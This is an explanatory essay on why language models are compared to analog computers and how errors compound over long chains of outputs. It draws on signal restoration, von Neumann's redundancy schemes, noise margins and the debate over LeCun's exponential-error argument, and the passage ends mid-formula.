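# Current AI as an Analog Computer: How Errors Build Up in Long Chains of Model Outputs, and What Could Contain Them

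## What it means to call current AI an analog computer

Some researchers and engineers compare today's deep-learning systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, to analog computers. The comparison is mostly about error. Each model output has some chance of being slightly wrong, and because later outputs build on earlier ones, mistakes may accumulate as noise does in a chain of analog circuits. The view has no founding text. Its proponents make different but related arguments and disagree about a good deal, including whether being analog is a weakness.

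### A slide rule and an abacus

A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths. Its scales space numbers by their logarithms, so adding the length for 2 to the length for 3 gives a length very close to the one for 6. The user reads the result by eye, and a careful user gets about three significant figures. If each setting is off by one part in a thousand, always in the same direction, the answer is off by about one percent after ten multiplications in a row, and the user can't see that error on the instrument.

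An abacus represents numbers by the positions of beads, each pushed to one end of a rod or the other. A bead that sits a millimetre out of place still counts as one bead, and the next push corrects its position, so the displacement never affects the answer. The drawback is that no bead position represents a value between two counts. An abacus also doesn't correct larger errors. If a user moves one bead too many, the total is wrong, and the abacus stores it as reliably as it would the right one.

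Quanta Magazine's *What Is Analog Computing?* classes the slide rule as analog and the abacus as one of the earliest digital computers. Analog computation works on continuously variable quantities, so a small disturbance changes the result and nothing rounds it away. Digital computation works on a few separated values, and each stage moves a disturbed signal to the nearest allowed one. Engineers call this signal restoration, since it returns a slightly disturbed signal to its exact intended value before the signal is used again. In *Morphogenesis for the Design of Design* (2019), the physicist Neil Gershenfeld defines "digital" by this restoration and treats the ones and zeroes as incidental. Electronic chips restore signals by leaving a gap between the voltage ranges that represent 0 and 1. *Harnessing the Power of the Second Quantum Revolution* (2020) describes the effect as coarse-graining,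 in which small noise does not accumulate and only a disturbance bigger than the grain needs active correction. The same essay treats precision as a resource that every computation requires, and the requirement could grow exponentially for hypersensitive computations.

Many systems are both analog and digital. In *The Third Law*, the historian of technology George Dyson (2019) gives the example of a tree, which responds to its surroundings continuously, but its rings are a digital count of the years. He thinks there is no precise line between the two kinds of computing. Language models also mix the two, on every word.

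### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber et al., 2024) gives the standard definition of a model as a function $\psi: V^* \to P(V)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary, $V^*$ is the set of all token sequences, and $P(V)$ is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. The function takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token.

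In between, the model works on quantities that vary continuously for all practical purposes. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model, and each layer adjusts the numbers. Each layer includes attention, which lets one position in the text draw on others. For each position, attention computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds in a weighted average of vectors derived from them. If a story mentions a key in a drawer and some lines later reads "she opened the", a good model puts a lot of weight on "drawer". Because the weights are also continuous, one that ideally would be zero may come out at 0.02. This mixes in a little information from an irrelevant word, and the layer has no rule that resets the weight to zero.

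After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible token. A decoding rule then picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text. A thousand-token answer takes a thousand rounds. The outputs form a chain, a sequence in which later outputs depend on earlier ones. Agents produce even longer chains. An agent is a model run in a loop that chooses actions, receives their results and continues towards a goal.

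### Analog behavior on digital chips

All of this runs on ordinary digital processors, mostly graphics chips, which store each number in a fixed count of bits and keep those bits intact. Even the random draw comes from a deterministic number generator, so *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) can treat the whole system as a deterministic Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealization of a digital computer. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls today's models digital for a different reason, which is that exact copies of one model can run on different hardware, train on different data and pool what they learn by averaging their changes. Knowledge that depends on the quirks of one piece of analog hardware is lost when that hardware fails.

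So "analog" has to describe the computation one level above the bits. Suppose the vector that should lead to the digit 7 is slightly too close to the one for 9. The chip stores, copies and passes on that error exactly, because its circuits restore bits and have no way to check what the vector should have been. In *The long future of artificial intelligence* (2021), the programmer Linus Lee distinguishes the kind of computation a system performs from the material it runs on, and likens neural networks on conventional chips to a quantum computer simulated on a classical one. The reverse has also happened. Early electronic computers, as Dyson points out, were digital machines made from vacuum tubes, which are analog components.

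Numerical rounding is a real but narrower issue. Digital chips cannot hold a continuous quantity exactly, and *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on the round-off errors that arise as vectors pass through the layers. *Never Twice the Same Color*, a post on the blog Tinkering with Time, Tech, and Culture, lists such errors among several reasons for the analog comparison, along with the models' size and density, attention, and the random choice of tokens. It argues that parallel operations on graphics chips finish in varying order, which changes results around the tenth or twelfth decimal place, and that a huge model can amplify the difference. The initial differences can be much larger than that, since models often compute in 16-bit formats that keep only two or three significant figures. But this argument is about repeatability,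 which is separate from accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong sum every time or ten differently worded explanations that are all correct. The worry about compounding error is about accuracy, and it would remain even if every chip rounded identically.

Analog AI chips are a separate subject, because their physical noise does not affect a model running on a digital chip. Engineers build analog chips mainly to save power. Hackaday's *analog optical computer for inference and combinatorial optimization* (2025) describes one that multiplies matrices with light. *Closing the accuracy gap between analog and digital AI*, a post by researchers who work on analog memory, reports that errors in such hardware accumulate from layer to layer and that a programming technique nearly removes the resulting loss of accuracy.

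### The argument as a list of premises

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. Each step of a model's work carries a small error.
2. Later steps use the outputs of earlier steps.
3. Nothing restores the signal on the way.
4. Therefore long chains fail.
5. Therefore AI needs a new abstraction, a layer with rules exact enough that its users can ignore how the layer below works.

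The claim that each step carries some error is empirical and easy to support. The paper *A model of errors in transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) looks at simple deterministic tasks, such as arithmetic on large numbers, where only one output is right. Even state-of-the-art models make mistakes on these tasks. Raju and Netrapalli model the mistakes as an accumulation of errors in a much simpler process, and use this to derive a formula for how accuracy drops as the task gets harder.

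But a "small" error can be either slight or infrequent. A slide rule's error is slight and present every time. When a model writes out a long sum, most digits are exactly right and the occasional one is completely wrong. Rounding can correct a slight displacement but not a wrong digit, so an argument about slide rules can't be carried over to chatbots without accounting for the different kind of error.

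Later steps always depend on earlier ones, because the program feeds every token back into the model. How much one step depends on a particular earlier step has to be measured. A clumsy adjective in the opening paragraph rarely causes a wrong date on the third page, but an error in a subtotal affects every figure calculated from it.

Most of the dispute is over restoration. In *The Power of Discreteness (in Language Models)*, Manan Tomar (2025) states the general analog argument clearly. A system with continuous predictions makes some error at its first step and cannot keep it in check, so the error grows, while a discrete system sorts its prediction into a bin after every step and discards the excess. Tomar concludes that language models already prevent much of this accumulation because they choose from a discrete set of words, except when a prediction lands in the wrong bin. *Beyond Exponential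 Decay* (2025) also objects that models routinely correct themselves partway through an answer. If either point holds for a given task, the premise as written is false for that task, and the remaining questions are how much restoration happens and which errors it misses.

The three premises are therefore not enough to show that long chains fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* traces this part of the argument to Yann LeCun and to Dziri and colleagues, both in 2023. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra behind it but says the real question is whether two assumptions hold, that errors are independent and that the system cannot recover from them. Measurements can test both. The argument is also an objection only if chains fail at lengths people need.

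The call for a new abstraction is an engineering judgment. Meyerson and colleagues make a similar argument in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They observe that error correction lets people treat digital computers as deterministic even though individual bits go wrong all the time, and they argue that systems built from language models need their own error correction to scale. Someone could accept this and still doubt that a new abstraction is needed. Lower error rates per step might be enough for the tasks people care about, and error correction can be added as a procedure without creating a layer that lets users ignore what lies beneath it.

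### The nearest thing to a direct statement

Among named researchers, La Malfa and colleagues make the comparison most directly. They studied language models as "*analog* simulators of *digital* devices" by asking them to work out what short Python programs return without running the code. One test used programs with up to nine independent loops. They reason that if each loop goes wrong with probability $\delta$, "a consistent *analog* computer" gets the whole result of a program with $k$ loops right with probability $(1-\delta)^k$. With $\delta$ at 5% and nine loops, that is about 63%.

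The loops in that test do not feed one another, so the formula treats each as a separate chance to fail. It leaves out the actual analog worry, that an error travels down a chain and disturbs what comes after. The two best models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, both now long superseded, also showed no loss of accuracy as the number of loops rose to nine. Programs whose lines did depend on one another were harder. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, lists typical mistakes: a model misses that a variable is now zero, reuses an old value, or takes goods from one trader without giving them to the other. It notes that in such problems a small oversight can ruin the final result. These mistakes are like moving a bead too far on the abacus, and very little about them looks like drift.

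### Hillis and Dyson

In *Emergences*, the computer scientist Danny Hillis (2019) describes a pattern in how complicated things arise. Chemicals form circular chains of reactions that feed on the outside world, and in time "those analog systems invent a digital system, like DNA", which takes over handling information. After that, the interesting complexity grows inside the information system. Hillis sees the same pattern in multicellular organisms, with neurons, and in human societies, with language and then writing, which he calls a form of DNA for culture.

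Hillis does not predict that today's models, like the chemical soup, will give rise to a digital layer. The emergent intelligences in his talk are corporations and nation states, he does not call neural networks analog, and he says he wishes he could state the pattern more precisely. He also gives no reason why the digital system should appear. Gershenfeld does offer a reason, which concerns error. In ordinary chemistry, he says, a yield of a part per hundred is good. The ribosome, which assembles proteins, makes about one error in ten thousand steps, and DNA replication, which has an extra correction step, makes about one in a hundred million. Given those error rates, a long genome can survive copying only because something checks each addition.

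Dyson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He says nature uses digital code to store and copy genes but relies on analog computing for intelligence and control. He counts nervous systems as analog, whereas Hillis lists neurons among the information systems that take over. In Dyson's view, digital computing needs correction at every step because it can't tolerate errors, while analog computing can. His short Edge piece, *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, explains that a single change in digital code can alter an instruction entirely, which is useful to evolution from one generation to the next but "a crippling handicap" for control from one millisecond to the next. He expects thinking machines to be analog, possibly as higher-level processes running on digital components. That fairly describes a language model, although he wrote it before the current ones existed.

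The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Dyson's best case is steering and Hillis's is copying. A driver who drifts a few centimetres sees the edge of the road and steers back, so small errors do little harm. That correction depends on something outside the driver, and a genome copied for a billion years has no such reference. Language models do both kinds of work. An agent that runs its own code and reads the error messages is steering, while a model that multiplies two long numbers unaided is closer to copying. Because a model's output is made of discrete symbols, it also has the fragility Dyson describes in digital instructions. For example, one wrong digit in an account number sends the payment to a stranger.

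## How digital machines stop noise from building up

Electrical signals are never exact. A wire that should carry 5 volts may carry 4.8, because heat, neighbouring wires and small differences between parts disturb it. Digital machines can still run for billions of steps without drifting, because each stage restores the signal to close to its intended voltage. Parts also sometimes fail completely, and a machine needs spare copies of them to keep running.

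### Restoring a signal at every stage

Suppose a signal has two allowed levels, 0 and 1, with a threshold at 0.5, and passes through a row of stages that each add a random disturbance. If the signal starts at 1 and the first stage lowers it to 0.93, a restoring circuit compares 0.93 with the threshold and sends out 1.00. If the second stage then adds 0.08, the signal rises to 1.08, and the next restoring circuit again sends out 1.00. Without restoration, the second disturbance would move the signal from 0.93 to 1.01. The two errors nearly cancel in this case, but the signal still carries their sum, which tends to grow as more stages add disturbances.

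Independent disturbances partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of stages. If each has a standard deviation of 10% of the gap between levels, the drift after $n$ stages has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{n}$ times the gap. After 25 stages that is half the gap, and about 16% of signals are on the wrong side of the threshold. If every stage restores the signal, an error occurs only when the noise of a single stage exceeds half the gap, which is five standard deviations. For noise that follows the bell curve, the chance of that is about 3 in 10 million per stage, or 7 in a million over all 25.

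Reducing noise helps a restored signal far more than an unrestored one. If the noise falls from 10% to 5% of the gap, the unrestored signal takes 100 stages instead of 25 to drift as far. The restored signal fails only if noise shifts it by at least ten standard deviations, which has a probability below 1 in $10^{23}$. Real noise may not follow the bell curve that far out, so the exact figure means little. But at 20% noise, a restoring stage misreads about 0.6% of signals.

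Restoration fails if noise pushes a 1 down to 0.48. The circuit then outputs a clean 0, which carries no trace of the error that later stages could use to correct it. If each stage has a 3 in 10 million chance of such a flip, a chain of a million stages has about a one in four chance of at least one.

Telephone engineers used the same method to send speech over long distances as coded pulses. *An Experimental Multichannel Pulse Code Modulation System of Toll Quality* (1948), from Bell Labs, explains that a repeater can make received pulses "as good as new" if the noise on each link stays below the threshold. It adds that no repeater can fully repair a signal that has no standard values. A repeater that receives 0.93 on an ordinary analog line can't distinguish a 1.00 altered by noise from an accurate 0.93.

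### Noise margins

Real circuits don't switch at a perfectly sharp threshold, so engineers specify a range for each value. A problem sheet in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The digital abstraction* (2009) gives the rules, known as the static discipline, for a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0:

- if $V_{in} \le V_{IL}$, then $V_{out} \ge V_{OH}$;
- if $V_{in} \ge V_{IH}$, then $V_{out} \le V_{OL}$.

Suppose the four limits are $V_{OL} = 0.5$, $V_{IL} = 1.5$, $V_{IH} = 3.5$ and $V_{OH} = 4.5$ volts. A gate that sends a 0 must put out at most 0.5 volts, but the next gate must accept anything up to 1.5 volts as a 0. The one-volt difference is the noise margin, which is how far noise can shift the signal before the next gate may misread it. The margin for a 1 is also one volt. An input between 1.5 and 3.5 volts is not guaranteed to be read as either value.

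Signals recover because the rules are stricter for outputs than for inputs. A gate has to amplify to meet these rules. As its input rises two volts, from 1.5 to 3.5, its output must fall at least four volts, from 4.5 or more to 0.5 or less. The gate draws the energy for this from its power supply.

Danny Hillis built a computer from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. According to the notes on his book *The Pattern on the Stone* in *Book Summaries*, the first version had no restoring logic. Its strings stretched, errors added up from stage to stage, and the machine needed constant tuning and often made mistakes. *The Patterns on Stone 摘抄* (2016) quotes his conclusion that the hardware "must produce perfect outputs from imperfect inputs". He calls this the only known way to keep a complicated system under control. That seems too strong, since a driver's steering also keeps small errors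 in check.

### Von Neumann's complaint about logic

Restoration cannot correct a part that fails outright, such as a relay that sticks and sends a clean but wrong signal. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann complained that formal logic did not account for such failures. It covered only whether a finite number of steps leads to a result, and it treated all finite sequences of correct steps as equally good, whatever their length. In a real machine, every operation has a small chance of failing. Over a long enough chain, these chances add up until the output is worthless, unless something checks for failures.

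By von Neumann's figures, a fast machine might need $10^{12}$ operations for a typical problem, while engineers considered a telephone relay excellent if it failed about once in $10^9$ operations. A machine built from such relays would fail about a thousand times per problem. He wanted a new logic that accounted for the length of a chain of operations and for the possibility that any of them could malfunction.

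He also explained why computers are unusually vulnerable to errors. A radar set may perform billions of steps, but it mostly repeats the same measurement, so one bad step has only a small effect on the result. In a computation, one bad step can ruin the whole result, and he guessed that nearly 30% of steps are of this sort. The way a system represents numbers also affects how much damage an error does. A nerve signals pressure by how often it fires, and one missed pulse in a million hardly matters. Decimal notation needs only six or seven digits for a number of that size, but a single wrong digit can make it useless. He concluded that redundancy makes a system safer but less efficient.

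Computing did not develop as von Neumann expected. In *Von Neumann’s critique of automata theory and logic in computer science*, an online discussion of the lecture, one participant points out that engineers made hardware noise negligible, so they didn't need to rebuild computation around it. Another replies that von Neumann later showed how to make reliable gates out of unreliable ones.

### Voting with unreliable parts

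That later work began as lectures in 1952 and appeared in print in 1956. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, assumed that every part fails with the same fixed probability, independently of all the others. His first example is a circuit that stores one bit by feeding its output back into its input. If each cycle flips the bit with probability $e$, the chance that it is still right after $s$ cycles is

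$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2e)^s.$$

At $e = 1\%$ this falls to about 57% after 100 cycles, little better than a coin toss. In later work on the same problem, Gács (1986) concludes more generally that stored information decays unless a machine actively maintains it.

The remedy is to run three copies and take the majority. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability $p$. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, or if all three are, with probability $p^3$. The sum is

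$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

An error rate of 1% therefore becomes about 0.03%. If the copies are wrong more than half the time, voting makes matters worse.

So far the voting part is perfect. In practice it consists of the same unreliable components, so suppose it reverses its answer with probability $e$. The output is then wrong in two cases: the majority is wrong and the voter works, or the majority is right and the voter fails. Writing $M$ for $3p^2 - 2p^3$, the new error rate is

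$$p' = (1-e)M + e(1-M) = e + (1-2e)(3p^2 - 2p^3).$$

The output can never be more reliable than the last voter, since $p'$ is at least $e$ whenever $e$ is below one half. With $e$ at 1%, repeated voting lowers an initial error rate of 10% to 3.7%, then 1.4%, and eventually about 1.03%. With $e$ at 20%, the same initial rate rises to 22% after one vote and 42% after ten.

The dividing line is $e = 1/6$. To see why, let $d = \tfrac{1}{2} - p$ be the signal's advantage over a coin toss. Substituting this into the formula gives

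$$d' = (1-2e)\left(\tfrac{3}{2}d - 2d^3\right).$$

A vote can multiply a small advantage by at most 3/2, and the voter's own errors multiply it by $1-2e$. The advantage can grow only if $\tfrac{3}{2}(1-2e)$ is greater than 1, which means $e < 1/6$. At or above that value every vote shrinks the advantage, and the output approaches a coin toss however good the original signal was. Below it, the error rate settles at

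$$p_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1-6e}{1-2e}}\right),$$

which is only slightly above $e$ when $e$ is small.

The limit of almost 17% applies only where all three inputs should carry the same value. To compute, a machine also needs gates that combine differing values. Input errors can add up in those gates, so each vote also has to correct the errors from a computing step. Von Neumann found that parts in his general construction had to fail less than 0.73% of the time.

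A bigger problem was that the number of parts roughly triples with every step of depth, because the three inputs to a vote must come from separate circuits, and each of those needs three separate circuits before it. At 160 steps, which he did not think excessive for an ordinary calculation, the machine would need about $2 \times 10^{76}$ times as many parts.

### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann also proposed a scheme that needs fewer components. It replaces every wire with a bundle of $N$ wires that all carry the same bit. The bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on, and as a 0 if at most 7% are on. Computing on bundles spreads errors. For example, two five-wire bundles with one wrong wire each can combine into a bundle with two wrong wires. So a restoring stage follows each operation. In its simplest form, this stage mixes the wires at random and takes majority votes among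 groups of three, which pushes a bundle that is mostly on closer to fully on. This is signal restoration applied to the fraction of active wires instead of a voltage.

Reliability improves steeply as the bundle grows. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires goes wrong in about 3% of operations, but a bundle of 10,000 goes wrong only two or three times in ten billion. Von Neumann calculated that a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each switching every five microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He called this impractical for the technology of his day, though perhaps not for nerve tissue. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result, because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

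All of these figures assume that parts fail independently. Von Neumann called his error model unrealistic, since a part's failure rate may depend on its inputs, its age and its surroundings. If three copies each err 1% of the time, but a tenth of those errors come from a shared cause that affects all three at once, the vote fails about 0.12% of the time instead of 0.03%, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.1%. Shared errors also limit how much engineers can reduce the error rate by taking a vote among several outputs of a language model.

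Feedback can also create correlations where none existed. Von Neumann warned that if a wrong signal keeps returning to the part that produced it, "the machine remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them". He mixed the wires at random for this reason.

### What noise does to analog computation

Von Neumann also considered using a bundle as an analog device, with the fraction of active wires standing for a number between 0 and 1. This makes arithmetic easy. For example, a circuit can average two numbers by taking half the wires from each bundle. The bundle also carries more information than when it stands for a single bit. But with 20,000 wires, each operation may introduce an error of nearly 1%, and after a moderate number of operations the values "are more likely to resemble a random sampling of numbers than mathematics". He did not rule out that brains work like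 this, because a signal may pass through only about ten neurons in a row between a sense organ and a muscle, and a chain that short can tolerate errors that would make a longer one unreliable.

To correct errors in longer chains, he suggested a circuit with many stable levels that pulls the fraction towards the nearest level. This holds the fraction to a fixed precision but loses the values in between, so the signal becomes digital, with more than two possible values.

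Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, studied how noise affects analog computation in general. In their model, every intermediate value is slightly off all the time, whereas the parts in von Neumann's model usually work perfectly and occasionally fail completely. The machine's state is a fixed-length list of numbers within a limited range. At each step, the machine calculates a new state, which random noise then changes. After reading its input, the machine must answer yes or no correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed amount.

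A theorem about noisy analog machines shows that they can recognize only what a finite automaton can, which is a machine with a fixed, finite number of distinct states. A finite automaton can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, since that takes only two states, but it can't check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets balances, because the count of open brackets has no upper limit. The theorem requires the noise to be spread out fairly smoothly, but it holds however small the noise is, even if the machine has unlimited running time and perfectly exact parameters. Without noise, a single number could store an unlimited amount of information in its decimal places, but noise makes all but the first few places useless.

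A larger disturbance can also do less harm than a smaller one. Maass and Orponen compare noise that moves a value $x$ close to $-x$ with noise that moves it a short way in an unpredictable direction. The first kind moves the value further but seems less harmful, presumably because a later step can reverse a predictable change of sign.

They also proved that for any task a finite automaton can perform, some analog network can perform it with perfect reliability, as long as the noise never exceeds a certain bound, so such a network in effect has a noise margin.

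The theorem has limited relevance to practical machines. A laptop with a fixed amount of memory is a finite automaton with an enormous number of states, so noisy analog machines are not weaker in this respect than digital machines of fixed size. Digital machines differ in that their memory can grow without limit as their owners add parts. The theorem also does not apply directly to a language model on a digital chip, because no random noise disturbs the model's stored numbers.

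### Deutsch on universal computers

The physicist David Deutsch uses error correction to explain why universal computers are digital. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. In a talk on Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century calculating machines, Deutsch (2018) says the step to universality can be small. Babbage's Difference Engine could calculate only polynomials in one variable. Babbage added a few conceptually simple features to its design to create the Analytical Engine, which could have calculated any computable function to any finite precision.

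The blog post *Error Correction is the Beginning of Infinity* (2012) summarizes Deutsch's argument about errors from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Heat and electrical noise disturb an analog computer as it works, and the accumulating errors limit how long its computations can be. A universal machine can't have such a limit, so it must correct errors throughout the computation. Digital machines can do this because their values are discrete.

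The argument is convincing for computations of unlimited length, and Maass and Orponen's theorem supports it. It doesn't show that two values are better than ten, or that analog machines are useless for shorter work. Vannevar Bush's Differential Analyzer, the first large, well-integrated computing machine, was an analog device that calculated with rotating disks. In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann described the advantage of digital machines as one of degree. Analog machines could easily reach a precision of one part in a thousand, but one in 100,000 was very difficult and one in a million was impossible with the technology of the time. A digital machine reaches one in a million with six decimal places, and adding an eleventh place to a ten-place machine makes it only about 10% bigger.

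### Layers that hide the voltages

A gate that obeys the static discipline turns valid inputs into valid outputs, with some margin for noise. Its output is a valid input for the next gate, so an engineer can connect millions of gates without recalculating the noise for each arrangement. According to a handout from an edX circuits course, logic designers "do not have to care about what is inside a gate". They can work with a table of zeros and ones.

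In *The Pattern on the Stone*, Daniel Hillis calls this functional abstraction and describes how it repeats at higher levels. Gates form circuits that add and store numbers, and those circuits carry out a fixed set of machine instructions. Software converts programs written in a programming language into those instructions. The upper layers can stay the same when the hardware changes, so the logical design of an adder made for relays also works with transistors.

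Each layer is exact only in what its rules cover. Von Neumann gave the example of a machine that holds ten-digit numbers. It multiplies two of them into an exact twenty-digit product, but must drop the last ten digits to store the result. The stored number is slightly wrong even though every gate worked correctly. Over a long calculation, these rounding errors can accumulate much like analog noise, and restoring the voltages does not remove them.

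## The arithmetic of compounding error and its assumptions

Suppose a model gets each step of a task wrong with probability $e$. Its step accuracy, the probability that a step is correct when its inputs are correct, is then $1-e$. It gets two steps right with probability $(1-e)^2$, and every further step multiplies the figure by $1-e$ again. A chain of $n$ steps is therefore fully correct with probability

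$$(1-e)^n.$$

If each step is 99% accurate, a chain of 10 steps succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of 100 steps 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

A step can be a token, a line of reasoning or an agent's action, and the error rate has to be measured for the same unit. If each token in a ten-token step goes wrong 0.1% of the time, the whole step goes wrong about 1% of the time. An error rate of 1% per token would be much worse, because half of all answers would contain an error within about fifty words.

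Besides independent errors and no chance of recovery, the formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, as Miranda points out.

### LeCun's case against autoregressive models

Autoregressive models, including today's chatbots, produce each token from the tokens before it. The best-known use of the formula against such models is in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. He pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Every token has a probability $e$ of leaving the smaller tree, so an answer of length $n$ is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. He concluded that autoregressive language models "are doomed", that nobody can make them factual or controllable, and that only a major redesign could fix this. His proposed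 replacement would predict an abstract representation of what comes next rather than every detail, and would plan by searching for actions that reach a goal.

Miranda traces the argument to LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, while *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) cites a slide from a March 2023 debate at New York University. In discussing why scaling is not enough, the position paper gives two reasons other than compounding error. Models built on tokens suit text better than continuous signals such as video, and they can do only very limited forms of reasoning. LeCun's doubts about language models therefore don't all depend on the formula. He still held them in April 2026, when he told an audience at Brown University that these models are not the future of AI (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach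 to AI*, Brown University, 2026).

LeCun has acknowledged that the formula assumes errors are independent. He called this "a very strong assumption" in the interview in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and a later version of the slide, which appears in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the words "assuming independence of errors". Fridman also asked whether training on mostly true text might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun answered that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that there are far too many other prompts to cover. His answer gives a reason to expect a high error rate on unusual prompts, but it doesn't show that a model can't return to a correct answer after making an error.

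### How step accuracy sets the length of a task

The same formula also gives the longest chain that a system can complete at a required success rate. If $p$ is the step accuracy and $s$ the success rate, the length $H$ satisfies $p^H = s$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Proposition 1 in Sinha and colleagues' paper assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of error and that the model never corrects its mistakes. Under these assumptions, the chance of completing the whole chain correctly falls to 50% after 69 steps at 99% step accuracy, and after 693 steps at 99.9%.

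When $p$ is close to 1, $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$, so the 50% horizon is roughly $0.693/(1-p)$. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, even if accuracy changes little. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.1% adds about 8 steps, while raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 350. In general, a small gain $\Delta p$ adds about $0.693\,\Delta p/(1-p)^2$ steps.

Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from this. When a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, its progress seems to be slowing, but the length of task it can complete doubles each time. One participant in a 2023 forum debate, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, uses the same arithmetic to support LeCun, arguing that halving the error rate would be an outstanding achievement but would "merely" double the length of a coherent text. They disagree about how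 hard it is to halve the error rate, which can't be determined from the formula.

The choice of a 50% success rate also makes long chains look more practical than they are for users who need higher reliability. At 99% step accuracy, a user who needs 90% success can allow at most 10 steps, and a user who needs 99% success can allow only one.

### When the error rate varies

Tasks differ in difficulty, and this alone can make success rates depart from the formula. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks without an error, compared with the 37% given by the formula. At 1,000 steps it still completes 50%, because it gets all the easy tasks right. Extrapolating from an average error rate on short tests can therefore underestimate how often long chains succeed.

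The error rate can also change within a chain. Sinha and colleagues found in their experiments that step accuracy falls as a task goes on, which makes the simple formula too optimistic. *Beyond Exponential Decay* emphasizes that most tokens instead become easier to predict as text accumulates, because grammar and earlier content leave fewer plausible choices. It distinguishes these from a minority of key tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, which depend on distant context or general knowledge. A wrong key token can lead to a fluent continuation built on a false premise.

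If a text of $n$ tokens contains $k$ key tokens, the paper's formula is

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for key tokens and all other tokens. How quickly reliability falls then depends on how $k$ grows with length. The paper considers growth with the logarithm of the length, growth with its square root, and a fixed maximum. The table adds a constant share for comparison. It assumes a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the rest.

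| Number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of the text | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| Square root of the length | 73% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10 times the natural logarithm of the length | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Fixed at 50 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

The main measurement the paper cites is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context. This supports the idea that few tokens are decisive, but a constant 9% share still gives exponential decay, only at a slower rate. The gentler curves require the share of key tokens to shrink as texts get longer, which the paper hypothesizes. The paper also acknowledges that no one has measured $k$ and both error rates together on one benchmark.

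The error rate for the other tokens must also fall almost to zero. If each had a 0.01% chance of a significant error, a text of 10,000 tokens would avoid such errors only about 37% of the time. For now, the distinction is a good reason to reject a uniform error rate per token, but it doesn't establish how reliability changes over very long outputs.

### When errors lead to more errors

Independence matters less to the formula than the debate suggests. For any chain, the probability of getting every step right is exactly

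$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n),$$

where $e_t$ is the chance of an error at step $t$ when every earlier step was correct. What happens after the first error doesn't enter the calculation, since the chain is no longer flawless. If $e_t$ is the same at every step, the product is $(1-e)^n$, even if one error makes the next far more likely.

Correlation matters when someone estimates $e$ by counting wrong steps. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong, but the errors come in runs of ten. A run then begins at only about one step in a thousand, so about 90% of 100-step chains contain no errors. If the same share of wrong steps were scattered independently, 37% of chains would contain no errors.

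Errors that breed errors do most of their damage once a chain has gone wrong. A participant in the forum debate gives the example of a chatbot that writes a chess commentary. It states that a player has captured the queen when nobody has, takes its own sentence as true, and goes on to propose senseless moves. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this feedback with a simple model, in which the chance of failure at step $t$ is

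$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

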